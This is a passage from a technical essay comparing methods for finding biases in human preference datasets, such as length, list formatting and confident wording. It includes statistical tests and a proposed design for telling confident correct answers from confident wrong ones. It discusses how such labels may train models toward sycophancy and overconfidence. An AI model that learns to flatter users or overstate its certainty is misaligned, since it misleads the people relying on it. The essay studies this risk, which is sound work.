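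This test is fairly lenient. With 300 pairs and a correction for 32 features, a description with a correlation of about 0.18 would pass but miss most of what the feature responds to. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions are incomplete and recommend reading pairs with a range of values before relying on a description.

The third step brings in the labels. For each feature, WIMHF fits a logistic regression:

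P(annotator chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β × feature + γ × length difference))

The length difference is Response A's word count minus Response B's. The coefficient β measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice between responses of similar length. Without the length term, the coefficient for a feature that tends to lengthen responses, such as hedging, could reflect a general preference for long answers. WIMHF also expresses the effect as a change in win rate. On Chatbot Arena, for example, formatting with headings, lists and bold text raises a response's predicted chance of winning by 19 percentage points, and refusing the request lowers it by 31 points.

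A feature is measurable but not expressed if it has a clear description but no significant effect. On Chatbot Arena, 22 features passed the fidelity test, but only 7 of them predicted the votes. On Community Alignment, 29 of the 31 features that passed predicted the votes.

The regression controls only for length, so a feature's estimated effect can still include the effect of something else that tends to accompany it, such as accuracy. Movva and colleagues don't claim that the features cause the choices, but they point out that a model can learn a feature from the data even if the feature doesn't cause them. They also removed the questions they could identify as having objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems. That makes sense for studying subjective preferences, but it removes many of the pairs in which an auditor could check whether the more confident response was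 right.

### How much the features explain

To see how much of the annotators' behaviour the features capture, Movva and colleagues predicted each pair's label from all its features together. They compared the results with those of a reward model fine-tuned on the same dataset, which served as an estimate of the best achievable prediction. They measured both by AUC, the probability that a predictor rates Response A's chances higher in a random pair where the annotator chose A than in one where the annotator chose B. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

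| Dataset | Reward model | Regression on full embeddings | WIMHF features | Features' share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |
| Average | 0.766 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 67% |

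(The Reddit pairs are comments replying to the same post, with upvotes in place of an annotator's choice.)

The average is impressive for a method that describes each pair with about four numbers. The features capture nearly everything this reward model could learn from the votes on Chatbot Arena, but they miss most of it on HH-RLHF. Much of that loss happens before the autoencoder is applied, since a regression on the full embeddings reaches only 0.647. The embeddings may leave out details that mattered to the annotators, or the details may matter in combinations that a simple regression can't represent.

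These scores come from the features' numerical values. The descriptions a developer reads match those values only approximately, so she probably learns somewhat less from them than the scores indicate. The descriptions do have some independent support. Three outside machine learning researchers reviewed 47 of the most predictive features, and by their median ratings all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful. Many features also matched reasons that annotators had written.

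### WIMHF compared with ICAI

Movva and colleagues also ran ICAI, with its original code and settings, on five datasets. They took the top ten features from each method and counted how many significantly predicted the label after controlling for length and the method's other nine features. In a stricter test, they put all 20 features from both methods into one regression, so a feature counted only if it helped predict the label beyond what the other 19 could.

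| Dataset | WIMHF alone | ICAI alone | WIMHF, joint regression | ICAI, joint regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 7 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Community Alignment | 9 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| HH-RLHF | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (a safety dataset) | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Reddit | 10 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Total out of 50 | 43 | 28 | 34 | 21 |

ICAI also missed some of the largest effects. None of its ten principles for Chatbot Arena suggested that voters favoured unsafe responses or liked formatted text. On Community Alignment, it missed a strong dislike of responses that emphasise sustainability, which lowered the win rate by 34 points. (This probably has little to do with annotators' views on the environment. The responses often raised sustainability when the user had asked about something else, such as what to wear to a formal event.)

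The LLM's tendency to give general explanations is a more likely reason for these omissions than ICAI's minimum relevance of 10%. Refusals appeared as a difference in 16% of the Arena pairs, formatting in 45% and sustainability in 13% of the Community Alignment pairs, all above that minimum. One of ICAI's significant principles for Arena was "addresses the user's request with creativity and clarity". A rule that general can fit a vote for an explicit story over a refusal without showing what the user had requested.

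The comparison favours WIMHF in some ways, and WIMHF's developers ran it. They ranked WIMHF's features by their coefficients in a regression that controls for length, which is close to the test itself, while ICAI ranks principles by vote counts and doesn't adjust for length. An LLM had to apply ICAI's written principles to each pair, whereas WIMHF's values seem to have come directly from the autoencoder, so WIMHF would not have lost points if its descriptions didn't match its features. Movva and colleagues also did not test which method's list would help an LLM judge reproduce more labels, which is ICAI's stated objective. The effects ICAI missed are stronger evidence than the totals, because a developer reading its list for Chatbot Arena would not have learned that voters vote against refusals.

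ICAI did better on PKU-SafeRLHF in the joint regression, and 21 of its principles remained significant alongside WIMHF's features. Movva and colleagues conclude that the two methods can complement each other, with ICAI supplying more general principles and WIMHF more specific ones.

### Asking an LLM how responses differ

An LLM can also propose candidate principles without seeing the labels. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to compare two models. GPT-4o reads the models' answers to five prompts at a time and names axes on which they differ, such as formal to friendly. Two cheaper LLMs then judge which answer ranks higher on each axis. The system drops an axis if the judges agree too little or if it barely separates the models. It then generates new axes to distinguish the answers that it still attributes to the wrong model.

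In a comparison of Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on Chatbot Arena, VibeCheck's axes identified which model had written an answer 80% of the time, against 72% for ten axes that GPT-4o had listed in advance. VibeCheck's axes predicted users' preferences with 61% accuracy, about the same as GPT-4o's. That makes sense, because VibeCheck searches for differences between two models, and users may not care about those differences. Both lists included an axis about confidence.

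VibeCheck also shows how an LLM's weaknesses can limit what it proposes. Dunlap and colleagues compared its findings with those of 200 people who had studied differences between ChatGPT's answers and human ones. VibeCheck found most of the same differences but missed that ChatGPT may fabricate facts. Dunlap and colleagues attribute this to a weakness of the GPT model that proposed the axes. If an LLM can't recognize a false statement, it can't suggest that annotators are rewarding one. Repeated runs can also produce different axes.

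In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) ask an LLM for reasons to choose each of two options, without telling it which one a person picked. The LLM condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, and a regression links each dimension to a direction in embedding space. For LLM responses, 15 dimensions captured about 6% of the variation, compared with 14–17% for moral dilemmas, films and wines. The low figure suggests that the reasons an LLM can generate in advance cover only a small part of how responses differ, though most of that variation may be irrelevant to people's choices.

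### Testing a preset list

A developer who already knows which biases worry her can skip the search for principles. Feedback Forensics, by Findeis and colleagues, provides a list of traits, including "makes more confident statements" and "acknowledges own limitations or uncertainty more". For each pair and trait, an LLM decides which response shows the trait more, or answers "both" or "neither". The toolkit then compares these answers with the human choices and computes a score that combines agreement and relevance. Because the list stays the same, results are easier to compare across datasets than when a method generates a new list each time.

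Findeis and colleagues compiled the list from research on annotator biases, online discussions of models' personalities, and traits already found with ICAI and VibeCheck. They say it can't be complete, and they let users add their own traits or generate new ones with ICAI.

A preset list ensures that every bias on it gets tested. If ICAI or WIMHF returns nothing about agreement with the user, annotators may not care about it, the responses may not differ in it or may differ too rarely, or the LLM may have described it as something else. Testing for it directly narrows down the explanations. If the LLM answers "both" or "neither" for almost every pair, the dataset can't be used to measure the preference. If the LLM often picks one response but its picks don't match the annotators' choices, the preference is measurable but the annotators didn't express it. Both conclusions assume that the LLM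 recognises the trait reliably.

A preset list misses any bias that nobody has named. Few people would have thought to include advice about sustainability, for example, but it had one of the largest effects in Community Alignment. Sycophancy and overconfidence already have names, so a developer should test for them directly and use discovery to look for other biases.

The two approaches also work well in sequence. Movva and colleagues had an LLM check 10,000 pairs from every dataset for 12 features that WIMHF had discovered. Flippant jokes raised a response's chance of winning on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered it on HH-RLHF, so developers who mix these datasets may be training on contradictory preferences.

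## Scoring a principle as a sign of bias

An LLM can propose hundreds of candidate principles for one dataset, and most aren't worth investigating. Before a developer treats one as a sign of bias, she needs to know how often it applies, how well it predicts the annotators' choices when it does, and whether chance could explain the result. She can answer these questions with scores, but she can't use them to determine whether the preference is harmful.

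### From votes to scores

The scores start from the votes in ICAI's fourth step, where an annotator model decides which response in each pair a principle favours, if either. Two shares summarise the votes:

relevance = pairs where the principle favours one response ÷ all pairs

principle accuracy = relevant pairs where it favours the chosen response ÷ relevant pairs

A coin toss would reach an accuracy of 50%, so what matters is the distance from 50%. Cohen's kappa (κ), a standard measure of how far two annotators agree beyond chance, expresses that distance on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance:

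κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Researchers usually estimate chance agreement from how often each annotator gives each answer. In Feedback Forensics, for example, Findeis and colleagues had two people judge whether the trait "makes more confident statements" was relevant to each of 101 pairs. The two agreed 79% of the time, but both strongly favored the same answer, so they would have agreed about 77% of the time by chance. κ was therefore only 0.10, so relevance is evidently hard to judge, even for people.

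When the toolkit compares a principle with human choices, it sets chance agreement at 50% instead of estimating it. It shuffles the two responses before the annotator model reads them, so the model can't share a human habit of, say, picking the second response. Estimating chance agreement would distort scores on MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs in which 77% of the labels favour the response stored second. For example, the score for "is more concise" would shrink from −0.29 to −0.06.

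With chance agreement at 0.5, the formula becomes simple:

κ = (accuracy − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 2 × accuracy − 1

The toolkit's main score, strength, multiplies this by relevance:

strength = κ × relevance = relevance × (2 × accuracy − 1)

Strength is ICAI's ranking score (correct minus incorrect votes) divided by the number of pairs. The certainty rule in the cooking example scored 6 on 12 pairs, so its strength is 0.5. Both scores rank a dataset's principles in the same order, but strength also allows comparisons between datasets of different sizes.

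A judge that follows one principle wherever it applies and guesses at random elsewhere should reproduce 50% of the labels plus half the principle's strength, or 75% for the certainty rule. Strength therefore measures how much a principle would help to reconstruct the labels by itself, although Clifford and colleagues found that relevance and accuracy were poor predictors of how well a whole list of principles performs.

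Strength is also less sensitive than accuracy to how many borderline pairs the annotator model counts as relevant. If the model counts another 1,000 such pairs as relevant and votes on them roughly at random, relevance rises and accuracy falls, but the number of correct votes minus incorrect votes stays about the same.

Movva and colleagues score each WIMHF feature by the length-controlled change in win rate. This is how much more likely Response A is to win when it has more of the feature than when Response B has more, averaged over the pairs in which the responses differ on the feature.

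The change in win rate is a version of κ adjusted for length. Without the length control, the two would be equal. For example, if a principle is 60% accurate, a response wins 60% of the time when the principle favours it and 40% of the time when the principle favours the other response. That is a change of 20 points, or 0.2, and κ is also 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. The change in win rate doesn't measure how common the feature is, which Movva and colleagues report separately as prevalence.

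For refusals on Chatbot Arena, WIMHF and Feedback Forensics give similar results once the size of the effect is multiplied by how often it applies. WIMHF's change of −31 points times the feature's prevalence of 16% gives −0.05. Feedback Forensics found refusals relevant to only 7% of pairs but with a κ of −0.75, which also gives a strength of −0.05. The exact match is partly luck, since the samples differed and only WIMHF controlled for length. Still, a developer who compared −0.31 with −0.75 would wrongly conclude that the two methods disagreed.

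### ICAI's bias study

Findeis and colleagues tested whether ICAI can find biases in a study with three steps, using GPT-4o-mini throughout to save money:

1. They ran the first four steps of ICAI on 1,000 preference pairs, half from PRISM and half from Chatbot Arena. They set the number of clusters to 400, far more than usual, so that 400 different principles survived to be tested.
2. They read the results and picked out principles that looked like problematic biases. They favoured those with high accuracy, but also considered some that rarely applied.
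3. They tested the selected principles again on 13,253 pairs from PRISM, Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval.

The study left out ICAI's fifth step, which discards rare principles and ranks the others. People did that work instead and also decided what counted as a bias, which a principle's score doesn't show. Numbered lists had a strength of 0.11 on Chatbot Arena in this study, and "is more factually correct" had the same strength on Arena data in Feedback Forensics, but a preference for correct answers isn't a bias.

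The researchers selected principles by hand, so they could only pick biases they recognised. They chose the 19 principles in their published table to illustrate known and less-known biases, so we can't tell from the table how common biases are among all 400.

The table below covers three of the 19. Accuracy and relevance come from the study, and the other columns follow from them. The standard error, in percentage points, is the typical distance from 50% that chance alone would produce, and equals 50 ÷ √(relevant pairs).

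| Select the response that… | Dataset | Accuracy | Relevance | Relevant pairs | Standard error | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | AlpacaEval | 52.2% | 80.4% | 521 | 2.2 | 0.035 |
| | Chatbot Arena | 57.1% | 97.1% | 4,967 | 0.7 | 0.138 |
| | PRISM | 57.7% | 96.9% | 7,258 | 0.6 | 0.149 |
| provides a numbered list format | AlpacaEval | 73.4% | 12.2% | 79 | 5.6 | 0.057 |
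| | Chatbot Arena | 62.3% | 45.5% | 2,327 | 1.0 | 0.112 |
| | PRISM | 71.6% | 17.7% | 1,326 | 1.4 | 0.076 |
| presents a definitive stance without nuance | AlpacaEval | 58.6% | 10.8% | 70 | 6.0 | 0.019 |
| | Chatbot Arena | 57.1% | 11.4% | 583 | 2.1 | 0.016 |
| | PRISM | 49.1% | 31.2% | 2,337 | 1.0 | −0.006 |

The preference for long responses is clear on Chatbot Arena and PRISM, even though PRISM instructed its models to keep their responses short. It is not a preference for padding, since the principle "contains redundant information" picked the preferred response only 40% of the time on Arena and 35% on PRISM. On AlpacaEval, the length principle's accuracy is only one standard error above chance.

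The preference for numbered lists is clear on all three datasets. The list principle is more accurate than the length principle on each of them, but its strength is lower on Arena and PRISM because far fewer pairs there have a list in only one of the two responses.

### A definitive stance without nuance

The third principle in the table bears on overconfidence. On AlpacaEval it was relevant to 10.8% of 648 pairs, or 70 pairs, and favoured the chosen response in 41 of them. That gives a strength of

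0.108 × (2 × 0.586 − 1) = 0.019

To see whether chance could explain such a result, a developer can divide the distance from 50% by the standard error. This simplifies to

number of standard errors from chance = κ × √(relevant pairs)

A principle unrelated to the choices would land more than two standard errors from chance about 5% of the time. The results for the definitive stance are:

- AlpacaEval: 0.172 × √70 = 1.4
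- Chatbot Arena: 0.142 × √583 = 3.4
- PRISM: −0.018 × √2,337 = −0.9

Only the Arena result is clearly above chance, even though the principle's strength is slightly higher on AlpacaEval. Strength doesn't account for the number of relevant pairs, so a developer needs that number as well. Findeis and colleagues wrote that the principle performed well on both datasets, but on AlpacaEval's 70 relevant pairs, it would have to be right about 62% of the time to be two standard errors above chance. The AlpacaEval result could reflect a real preference or chance.

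The PRISM result is more informative, because 2,337 pairs are enough to rule out a preference as large as the one on Arena. Both the difference between the datasets and the length of the responses affect how to interpret the evidence on confidence. A definitive answer that leaves out qualifications is probably shorter than the other response, and Arena voters favour longer responses, so the raw accuracy of 57.1% may understate how much they like a definitive stance. Controlling for length would show whether it does.

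These standard errors assume that every pair is independent. In practice, one person often supplies several pairs, which makes the true uncertainty somewhat larger.

### Testing many principles at once

If a developer tests 400 principles that are unrelated to the annotators' choices, about 20 will still have accuracies more than two standard errors from chance. If each principle is relevant to 100 pairs, the highest accuracy should be about 65% by luck alone.

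The simplest way to correct for testing many principles at once is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Feedback Forensics and WIMHF both use it. For WIMHF's 22 interpretable features on Chatbot Arena, the threshold drops to 0.23%. ICAI counts votes but has no significance test, so users have to add one.

The number of tests to correct for depends on how the developer chose the principles. If she picks the best of 400 and reports their accuracy on the same pairs, she has to correct for all 400. The ICAI study tested its selected principles again on a larger test set, so correcting for the published results is enough. There are 57 of these results, from 19 principles on three datasets, so each has to lie about 3.3 standard errors from chance to pass. On Arena, the length principle passes easily at 10 standard errors, and the definitive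 stance principle barely passes at 3.4.

The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when principles overlap, as many do. On Arena, "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" had an accuracy of 57.1% and "is more concise and structured" had 42.9%, so the two are nearly the same test with opposite signs. A stricter threshold also makes a weak bias easier to miss, and an auditor may prefer investigating a few false alarms to missing a real bias.

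### When a harmful preference is rare

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, and users state a view in 5% of them. In each of those 500 pairs, one response agrees with the user more than the other does, and annotators choose the agreeing response 80% of the time. The principle "select the response that agrees with the user" then has 400 correct and 100 incorrect votes, and its strength is

0.05 × (2 × 0.8 − 1) = 0.03

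The length principle on Arena scored 0.14, more than four times as much, although it was right only 57.1% of the time. The evidence for the agreement principle is strong, with a result 13 standard errors from chance, but its score is low because strength can never exceed relevance. Even if annotators always chose the agreeing response, the principle would score only 0.05.

The principle also falls below ICAI's default floor of 10%. The assumption that it is relevant to 5% of pairs is realistic, since in Feedback Forensics "agrees with user even if factually incorrect" was relevant to 2% to 5% of the pairs in three datasets.

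The floor is meant to remove rules that are too specific to generalise, and it makes sense for small samples. In the 65 pairs that ICAI used for AlpacaEval, 5% is about three pairs, which is too few to establish anything. In the bias study, for example, "presents ambiguous or non-committal language" was 100% accurate on AlpacaEval, based on a single pair. But in a dataset of 10,000 pairs, 5% is 500 pairs, which is plenty. A minimum number of relevant pairs would work better than a minimum percentage. Findeis and colleagues greyed out results in their table that were based on fewer than 50 pairs, and 50 would be a reasonable floor here too, since a principle that is right 80% of the time needs only about 30 relevant pairs to pass the corrected threshold of 3.3 standard errors.

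Removing the floor isn't enough, because a principle with a strength of 0.03 will rarely make a list of the top five. Findeis and colleagues found a real example while comparing scores for Feedback Forensics. In a sample of 10,000 Arena pairs, one response was more offensive than the other in only 70. Voters chose the more offensive response in about 87% of those, which is six standard errors from chance and gives a κ of 0.74. Because so few pairs were relevant, the strength was only 0.005. The principle "Has more structured formatting" had a κ of just 0.24 but was relevant to 7,082 pairs, so its strength was 0.17.

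Findeis and colleagues use this case to argue for ranking by strength, because ranking by κ alone would have put offensiveness first, and they think most users learn more from traits that apply widely. That is reasonable for summarizing the dataset, but someone looking for harmful preferences would want to know about the 70 pairs, and a ranking designed to explain as many labels as possible hides them.

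WIMHF has no comparable floor and can report narrower preferences. On PRISM, for example, it found that answering questions about abortion with substantive information raised the win rate by 11 points, although this feature appeared in only 4% of pairs.

### Scoring the relevant pairs separately

A developer who suspects a narrow bias can score it within the part of the data where it could occur. For sycophancy, an LLM could read the prompts without the responses and mark those in which the user states a view. The developer would then calculate relevance, accuracy and strength on only the pairs with marked prompts. In the invented dataset, this leaves 500 pairs, and the strength of the agreement principle rises from 0.03 to 0.6.

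The same subset is useful for generating principles. An LLM shown 65 of these marked pairs would have many more chances to propose a rule about agreement than one shown 65 random pairs, of which about three would include a user stating a view.

Selecting pairs by their prompts also shows whether the preference can be measured. For example, users might state a view in 500 pairs, but the two responses might differ in how much they agree with the user in only 20 of them. The annotator model's votes alone would show the developer those 20 pairs, but not the 480 in which both responses treated the user's view the same way.

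She still has to separate the users who were right from those who were wrong. Suppose 400 of the 500 views were correct and 100 were mistaken. Two very different groups of annotators could produce the overall accuracy of 80%:

| | User is right (400 pairs) | User is wrong (100 pairs) | All 500 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 chose the agreeing response in | 350 (88%) | 50 (50%) | 400 (80%) |
| Group 2 chose the agreeing response in | 310 (78%) | 90 (90%) | 400 (80%) |

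Group 1 favoured agreement when the user was right and was indifferent when the user was wrong. Group 2 rewarded agreement with mistaken users nine times out of ten, which is strong evidence of a preference for sycophancy. To tell the groups apart, the developer needs a person or a reliable model to check the users' claims in only 500 pairs instead of 10,000.

Each subset adds more tests, and a developer who tries enough subsets will eventually find one where some principle looks alarming by chance. She should choose the subsets before looking at the labels, or confirm any finding on new pairs.

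## What extracted principles show about confidence

When one response is more confident than the other, annotators tend to choose it. In Feedback Forensics, Findeis and colleagues found a strength of +0.10 for "makes more confident statements" on Chatbot Arena, and −0.05 for "acknowledges own limitations or uncertainty more". Confident statements also score +0.10 on PRISM, but WIMHF found that responses asserting definitive opinions win less often there. Much of this apparent conflict comes from how the principles are worded. It is hard to tell whether these preferences would make a model overconfident, because none of the scores separates correct confident answers from incorrect ones.

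### Results by dataset

The two tables below give every result as a change in win rate, in percentage points. For Feedback Forensics and ICAI, this equals κ × 100. Only the WIMHF figures control for length.

The first two rows of this table come from Feedback Forensics and the others from the ICAI bias study by Findeis and colleagues. The percentage in brackets is the principle's relevance.

| Principle | Chatbot Arena | PRISM | Third dataset |
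|---|---|---|---|
| makes more confident statements | +23 (43%) | +22 (44%) | MultiPref: +29 (22%) |
| acknowledges own limitations or uncertainty more | −18 (27%) | −4 (36%) | MultiPref: +6 (14%) |
| presents a definitive stance without nuance | +14 (11%) | −2 (31%) | AlpacaEval: +17 (11%) |
| avoids acknowledging complexity of the issue | −24 (10%) | −26 (26%) | AlpacaEval: too few pairs |
| is overly general and vague | −46 (10%) | −48 (23%) | AlpacaEval: −39 (16%) |
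| emphasizes neutrality over providing information | −18 (10%) | +16 (46%) | AlpacaEval: too few pairs |

WIMHF learns separate features for each dataset, so its results don't line up in columns. These are the features that Movva and colleagues found on confidence and hedging:

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | cautious, noncommittal framing, such as disclaimers and hypotheticals | −21 | 22% |
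| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 | 24% |
| PRISM | asserts definitive opinions rather than uncertainty or neutrality | −8 | 22% |
| PRISM | expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 | 12% |
| PRISM | won't express personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
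| Reddit | gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 | 12% |
| Community Alignment | makes the answer depend on individual preferences and circumstances | +1 | 12% |

Of the 40 traits in Feedback Forensics, confident statements have the κ that varies least across the three datasets. The preference for them is moderate, with the more confident response winning about 61% of the time on Arena. Arena voters penalise responses that admit uncertainty, but on PRISM and MultiPref the effect is close to zero.

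The ICAI principles show that annotators don't simply reward certainty. Responses that avoid acknowledging complexity lose more often than they win on Arena and PRISM, by 5 and 11 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. Feedback Forensics reports a similar result for the trait "provides conclusions without full reasoning". The two responses differ on this trait in only 2% to 4% of pairs, but when they do, the one that shows more of it usually loses on all three datasets.

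Vagueness has the largest effect in either table, but it is different from uncertainty. "Many factors can affect a sourdough starter" is vague but expresses no doubt, while "there's perhaps a 70% chance that your kitchen is too cold" expresses doubt about a specific claim. A model could learn from these labels to avoid vague sentences like the first and still be honest about what it doesn't know.

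Findeis and colleagues' figures give little support for their further claim that the preference for assertiveness is notably common in political contexts. The principle "Lacks neutrality in political matters" matched the chosen response 49.6% of the time on Arena, across about 140 pairs, and only 38.9% of the time on PRISM.

### Why PRISM seems to reward and punish confidence

Suppose a PRISM participant asks whether religious schools should receive public money, and three models reply:

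- Response 1 says that it is only an AI and can't comment.
- Response 2 sets out the main arguments on each side in plain, assured sentences.
- Response 3 says that public money for religious schools is wrong.

All the PRISM results on confidence make sense if annotators prefer Response 2 to both of the others. Response 2 makes more confident statements than Response 1, so preferring it counts in favour of confidence. Response 3 asserts a definitive opinion and Response 2 doesn't, so preferring Response 2 counts against definitive opinions. Movva and colleagues interpret their results similarly, as showing that annotators want the model to engage with the question in a balanced way.

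Response 3 is arguably also more confident than Response 2, and pairs like that should lower the score for confident statements. The score is still positive, presumably because pairs like the first are more common or more one-sided. Refusing to answer has a strength of −0.05 on PRISM, so pairs with a refusal would account for half of the +0.10 score if the annotator model always treated the refusing response as less confident.

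WIMHF's length control may add to the difference between the methods, because PRISM annotators favour longer responses.

The HH-RLHF feature has a similar problem because its wording combines expressing uncertainty with deflecting. "I'm not certain, but a cold kitchen is the likelier cause" expresses uncertainty and still helps the baker, while "What makes you ask?" deflects and doesn't help at all. Both can count towards the feature, so a developer can't tell from the 14-point penalty whether annotators disliked the honest doubt or the missing answer. To find out, she would have to read the pairs or score uncertainty and deflection as separate principles.

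### What the annotator model counts as confident

Confidence is also hard to measure. Two people labelled 101 pairs for Feedback Forensics. When both saw a difference in confidence, they agreed on which response was more confident only 67% of the time. They agreed 89% of the time on which response was more verbose.

Different annotator models also give different results. Findeis and colleagues compared ten newer models with GPT-4o twice, using Gemini-2.5-Flash as the annotator model and then Claude-Haiku-4.5. GPT-5.1-Chat was slightly less confident than GPT-4o in Gemini's annotations (a strength of −0.12) but much more confident in Claude's (+0.44).

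The published scores suggest a reason. Across the ten models, the correlation between confidence and verbosity scores is 0.92 for Gemini and −0.33 for Claude. GPT-5.1-Chat writes much shorter answers than GPT-4o. Gemini may give higher confidence scores to fuller answers, while Claude may give them to answers with blunt conclusions, but ten models from three companies are too few to be sure.

Gemini-2.5-Flash also produced the +0.10 on Arena and PRISM, where annotators like long responses, so some of the apparent preference for confidence could be a preference for length. The annotator model can also change the size of the result. Confident statements scored +0.21 with GPT-4o-mini on 1,000 MultiPref pairs with expert labels, and +0.06 with Gemini on the full dataset with all the human labels. A developer should define confidence in the principle itself, for example as "uses fewer words such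 as 'may' and 'probably'", and repeat the test with a second annotator model.

### From a preference for confidence to overconfidence

If annotators prefer confident wording even between responses of equal length, the dataset may teach overconfidence. But there are at least two other explanations for the preference, each with some evidence to support it.

Confident answers may be correct more often. In Feedback Forensics, the response that the annotator model considers more factually correct also tends to be the one it considers more confident. Findeis and colleagues think the two qualities often do occur together in the responses, but that the model's own biases may exaggerate the link.

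The scores allow a rough test of how much of the preference for confidence correctness could explain. If annotators cared only about correctness, and confident responses won only because they tended to be correct, confidence could never have a higher strength than correctness, and could equal it only if the more correct response was always the more confident one. Correctness has a strength of 0.11 on Arena and 0.13 on PRISM, and confidence has 0.10 on both. For the scores to be this close, the more correct response would have to be the more confident one in over 90% of cases on Arena and over 85% on PRISM.

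An overlap that large seems unlikely, which suggests that correctness isn't the whole explanation. However, this argument depends on the annotator model identifying correct answers, and in the setup used for these experiments, its judgements of which response was more correct matched the human labellers' only 64% of the time. If it missed many real errors, the true strength of correctness could be much higher than 0.11, and correctness could be the whole explanation after all.

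The other explanation is that annotators are penalising needless hedging. In the ICAI study, Findeis and colleagues raise the possibility that people chose assertive responses to counteract models' tendency to over-qualify their answers. The Arena feature for cautious framing is consistent with this, since it covers disclaimers and hypotheticals as well as real doubt. If a model hedges an answer that it reliably gets right, penalising the hedge makes its stated confidence more accurate.

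WIMHF can't separate these explanations, because Movva and colleagues filtered out questions with objectively correct answers. They warn that a model trained on HH-RLHF may learn to avoid all uncertainty, instead of learning to give a helpful answer where it can. They see this as support for the finding in *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang, Ren and Sap, 2024) that training on HH-RLHF increases overconfidence. The two results are consistent, but the WIMHF feature doesn't establish that the annotators' dislike of uncertainty caused the overconfidence.

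### Assertive answers hide their errors

An older experiment came closer to separating tone from correctness. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) added hidden instructions to the prompts of five language models. One instruction asked for an authoritative and persuasive answer, another asked for a cautious and uncertain one, and others varied the complexity of the language. The models wrote 1,500 outputs, made up of summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated the outputs' overall quality, marked their errors, and rated their assertiveness and complexity. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

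Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers written without instructions about tone, although the researchers' own check found fewer in the cautious ones. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. These comparisons excluded refusals, which the cautious instruction had raised from 3.5% to 24% of outputs.

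Annotators who sincerely try to choose the correct response can still favour the confident one, because its tone makes it seem correct. The developer wants to separate a preference for confidence from a preference for correctness, but annotators partly mix the two in their own judgement.

Hosking and colleagues found other signs that people judge a response's factual accuracy by their general impression of it. In a first experiment with 900 outputs, they sometimes showed crowdworkers a response that a model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers marked these responses as less factual, even though the instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the request. Factual errors also lowered overall quality scores much less than refusals did.

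In the experiment on tone, assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. This is weaker evidence of a bias than it looks, because the instructions changed more than the tone. The instruction to be cautious also told models to act as if they didn't know the topic. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model said it didn't know much about it and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. Raters would mark that answer down even if they didn't mind hedging. Hosking and colleagues also say that the direction of causation is unclear, since people may perceive good answers as more assertive.

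The paper also includes preliminary evidence about training. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models at the same level of perceived quality. But the models differed in many ways besides RLHF, and all date from 2023 or earlier. The finding about crowdworkers probably applies better today than the finding about models, though newer models make errors that are harder to spot.

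### Scoring right and wrong answers separately

To find out whether a dataset rewards unjustified confidence, a developer should score "select the more confident response" separately on confident answers that are correct and on those that are incorrect. This requires questions with known answers. It also helps to note whether the hedged answer is correct, which gives four groups of pairs. The table shows how often the confident answer should win under three explanations:

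| Confident answer | Hedged answer | Annotators care only about correctness | Annotators dislike needless hedging | Annotators like confidence regardless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | about 50% | above 50% | above 50% |
| right | wrong | far above 50% | far above 50% | far above 50% |
| wrong | right | far below 50% | far below 50% | closer to 50%, or above |
| wrong | wrong | about 50% | 50% or below | above 50% |

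When both answers are right, a preference for the confident one is harmless, because a model should sound confident when it can answer reliably. Pairs in which both answers are wrong are the most informative, because choosing the confident one can't reward accuracy. If confident answers win more than 50% of these pairs, the labels reward unjustified certainty. This holds even if the annotators couldn't have known that the answers were wrong, since a reward model is trained only on which response they chose.

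Correctness should be judged by an answer key or by experts, not by the annotators who made the choices, because an assertive tone may have misled them. A language model can help if the developer first checks its judgments against people's. In the Feedback Forensics comparison, GPT-5-mini agreed with the human labellers about which response was more correct 96% of the time, and Gemini-2.5-Flash agreed 64% of the time, although GPT-5-mini's figure was based on three votes per pair and Gemini's on one.

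The annotations published by Findeis and colleagues allow a first test. On Arena, the annotator model marked a difference in confidence in 43% of the pairs and a difference in correctness in 30%. It must therefore have marked a difference in confidence but none in correctness in at least 13% of the pairs, or about 1,300 of the 10,000 in the sample. Anyone could calculate how often the more confident response won in those pairs. The result would still combine pairs where both responses were right with pairs where both were wrong, and the model's mistakes about correctness would affect it.

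New pairs would give clearer evidence. A developer could take an answer and edit only the words that express certainty, keeping the claims and the length the same, which avoids the problem with the sloe gin reply. She would do this for answers she knows to be right and others she knows to be wrong, then have annotators choose between the two versions of each. If annotators choose the more confident version 60% of the time, she would need about 100 pairs in each group to put the result two standard errors from chance, or about 400 if they choose it 55% of the time.

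## What extracted principles show about agreeing with the user

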